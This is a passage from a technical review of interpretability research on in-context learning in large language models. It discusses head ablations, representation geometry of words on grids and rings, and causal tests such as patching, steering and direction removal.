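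Arbitrary labels delayed alignment. When the researchers replaced "true", "maybe" and "false" with symbols in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, "False" appeared at layer 24, but the symbols did not appear until layer 45. Both remained near the final layers, and accuracy was lower than with ordinary labels. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar late change in next-word prediction in general. In later layers, the angles between hidden states come to match the similarity of the model's predictions, and intervening on those angles can control which word the model predicts.

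### Heads that separate and heads that align

Yang and colleagues then removed a tenth of the heads at a time. Removing the strongest previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, reduced accuracy from 80.57% to 33.11% and made the classes less separable. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy to 2.50% and damaged alignment, but left separability largely intact. Removing random heads left accuracy at 79.13%.

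Without demonstrations, removing the induction heads had almost no effect, but removing the previous-token heads still reduced separability. Separating the classes therefore seems to be part of how the model reads any sentence. In a test with famous people and their occupations, none of the demonstrations contained the correct label for the query, and removing the previous-token heads did more damage than removing the induction heads. This fits the view that induction heads help most when there is a correct label to copy.

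These ablations link the heads to both the geometry and the answer, but they don't show that the heads affect the answer through the geometry, because removing a tenth of the heads changes much else. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, the researchers averaged the output of the induction heads over prompts with demonstrations, then added that average to the hidden states of queries without demonstrations at layer 30. Accuracy rose substantially, so pushing hidden states in this direction affects the answer.

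They also kept only the ten leading directions of the hidden states and applied the output vectors immediately, skipping the remaining layers. In the layers just after alignment begins, this raised accuracy by more than 10 points, so the label information there lies in directions with high variance. The test can't show that the skipped layers use the same directions. For TREC, which has six labels, keeping only one or two directions reduced accuracy at every layer.

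### Labels made from principal components

Demonstrations may do more for separability when the classes are unfamiliar. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, created such classes from the model's own hidden states. They chose one principal component of the hidden states for a set of sentences, labelled each sentence by whether it fell above or below zero on that component, and put hundreds of the labelled sentences in a prompt. Models learned labels based on components 1 to 8 much better than those based on components 32, 128 or 512.

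For the easier labels, the two classes became more separable in the final layer with more examples. Across eight models, a measure of separability correlated with accuracy at 0.83. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, because the classes they studied, such as positive and negative reviews, were already separable without demonstrations.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable. The final hidden states are one step from the output, so a model that gives two groups of sentences different labels must have different final states for them. Some simple learning rules were more accurate than the model when applied to the same final states, so the model did not use all of the available separation.

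### A grid of words

The sharpest dispute over whether a model uses the geometry that a projection shows concerns graph tracing rather than label classification. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, where each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the previous one. The model's task is to continue the walk with a valid neighbour.

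They averaged the recent hidden states for each word and plotted the averages on two principal components. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results. When the words were days of the week on a shuffled ring, the first two components showed the normal order of the week. The shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth components, and the model still learned to follow it.

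To measure the match between the hidden states and the graph, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

E = Σ_neighbours ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to perform the task. This order is suggestive but not conclusive, because a by-product can also appear before the behaviour it accompanies. They also compared the model's accuracy curve with the curves expected from perfect recall of any word seen once before or twice before, and neither matched. A copying mechanism that needs more repetitions could still fit.

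Their intervention is stronger evidence. In the hidden state of the last word in the walk, they changed only the coordinates on the leading components, to match the average for another word on the graph. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word.

| Change to the hidden state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% |
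| No change | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |

Park and colleagues call this a preliminary test and conclude that the components have some causal role. But each word has its own place on the plot, so a point's coordinates also identify the word. Moving "apple" to the place of "sand" may make later layers process it as "sand" and retrieve what followed "sand" earlier. The same would happen if the 16 points were scattered at random. The experiment therefore shows that the coordinates affect the output, but not that their arrangement as a grid does.

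### A simpler origin for the grid

Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model can do the task without a map. Whatever followed "apple" earlier in a random walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid answer. Olsson and colleagues described a two-step circuit that copies in this way, with previous-token heads acting first and induction heads second.

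Arditi removed heads of each type from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | preserved |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing 32 random heads left the probability at about 0.85. Induction heads also matter in harder sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all of them reduced two small models to chance on sequences with a hierarchical structure.

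A clear grid with a probability of only 0.40 shows that the grid isn't enough for good performance, but the grid may still be necessary. If the induction heads used the grid as input, removing them would still leave it in place and lower the probability. Removing the previous-token heads harms both the grid and the copying, so that result doesn't show whether the model uses the grid.

The grid could come from previous-token heads, which add information about each word to the next word's hidden state. In a random walk these two words are always neighbours, so a word's hidden state, averaged over many visits, contains information about all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. The random vectors showed no grid when plotted, but a clear one appeared after one round of this mixing.

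A ring of ten words makes the arithmetic simple. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so suppose that they are exactly so and have length 1. The squared distance between any two words is then 2. Mixing replaces e_i with

e_i + (e_{i−1} + e_{i+1}) / 2

and the squared distance becomes 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all other pairs. Mixing also multiplies any pattern that completes k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2πk/10). The slowest patterns, with k = 1, grow by a factor of 1.81, while the one that alternates from word to word disappears. The two slowest patterns, a sine and a cosine, therefore become the first two principal components. Together they draw a circle and explain 60% of the variance, whereas any two components would have explained only 22% before mixing.

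In the real model, hidden states for "math" just after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as mixing predicts. Arditi acknowledges two gaps in the mixing explanation. Real heads transform what they copy instead of adding it unchanged, and previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears only after many words.

### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of the whole graph by combining stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring in one prompt. They report that when the prompt contained equal amounts of each and both graphs used the same 16 words, the two graphs appeared in orthogonal subspaces (every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other). They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend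 of the two graphs.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because principal components are orthogonal by construction, so the result may come from the method. Mixing could also produce both graphs. If the words' positions on the grid and the ring are unrelated, a pattern that changes slowly across the grid looks almost random on the ring. Mixing could then amplify each graph's slowly changing patterns in largely separate directions. Running Arditi's simulation on the combined walks would test this. For the ring, the normalised Dirichlet energy also rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, although a closer match to the graph should lower it.

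Kowalyshyn and colleagues also paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and copied the last token's hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. A score of 0 means that the model preferred the ring's neighbours as strongly as it did before the change, and 1 means that it preferred the grid's neighbours as strongly as it did in the original grid prompt. The score was 0.598 at layer 16 and 0.987 at layer 30. The score at layer 30 is almost inevitable, because the model has only 32 layers and the last token's hidden state already contains nearly the whole answer by that point.

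The patch also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. The researchers take this as evidence against simple copying. But the patched hidden state came from the grid prompt, where a 1,400-word walk crosses each of the 24 connections about 58 times. Induction heads could have copied those neighbours while the model processed the grid prompt, before the patch.

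Steering experiments give more convincing evidence. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added five times this difference to the hidden states for new ring prompts. This moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid's neighbours. A random vector of the same length moved them 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled graph labels had almost no effect. So the model's hidden states contain a general direction for the type of graph, and shifting them along this direction changes the output.

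At its natural size, however, the difference moved the model only 9% of the way. A vector five times as large may push hidden states to values they never take in ordinary use, which *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes as a key challenge for causal tests of geometry. The steering also had much less effect on neighbours that hadn't appeared in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably work together.

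### Structure that models fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it is present but plays no causal role in the response. They tested four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably produced a valid next word when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but they often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply. The hidden states matched the graph about equally well in both cases, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

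The copying account predicts this failure fairly naturally. In the second case, formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer, so an induction head at the end of the prompt no longer has that word as its current token. A model that could use a map of the graph should have less trouble with these extra tokens.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the hidden states matched the grid less well during the examples than during the walk. Part of the problem may therefore be that the structure fades before the model needs it, rather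 than that the model fails to use an intact structure. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay on a line but still failed on grids. Their hidden states weren't available, so their geometry couldn't be measured.

### Removing the structure

The plots of grids and rings show that the structure is present. In the tests that moved a word's coordinates or steered towards another graph, changing the hidden states along such directions changed the output. Neither establishes that the model relies on the structure during an ordinary walk, and the failures on delayed answers and new rules suggest that any reliance is narrow.

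The closest test of whether the model relies on this geometry is in Ransome (2026), *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. Ransome found three directions that captured most of the plotted structure over ten walks on the same grid, and removed them from the model's hidden states. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. When Ransome also removed the two attention heads most involved in copying, the total loss was roughly the sum of the losses from each removal alone. With 32 such heads removed, the probability was 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

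Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute, and the result makes it hard to call the plotted directions a pure by-product. But removing three random directions out of 4,096 is a weak control, because they normally hold less than 0.1% of the variance. The plotted directions also help distinguish the words, so removing them would harm copying even if the grid arrangement had no function. A better control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

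Label maps need the same kind of test. For head 32, this would mean editing the label tokens' keys to remove only the direction that separates the two classes on the plot, then comparing the effect with that of removing an equally large difference unrelated to class. Gao and Gao's key patches come closest to this test. They changed the keys of lookup heads but not the values, and the margin fell. But the patches replaced whole keys, so they can't show whether those heads depend on the direction that a plot would display.
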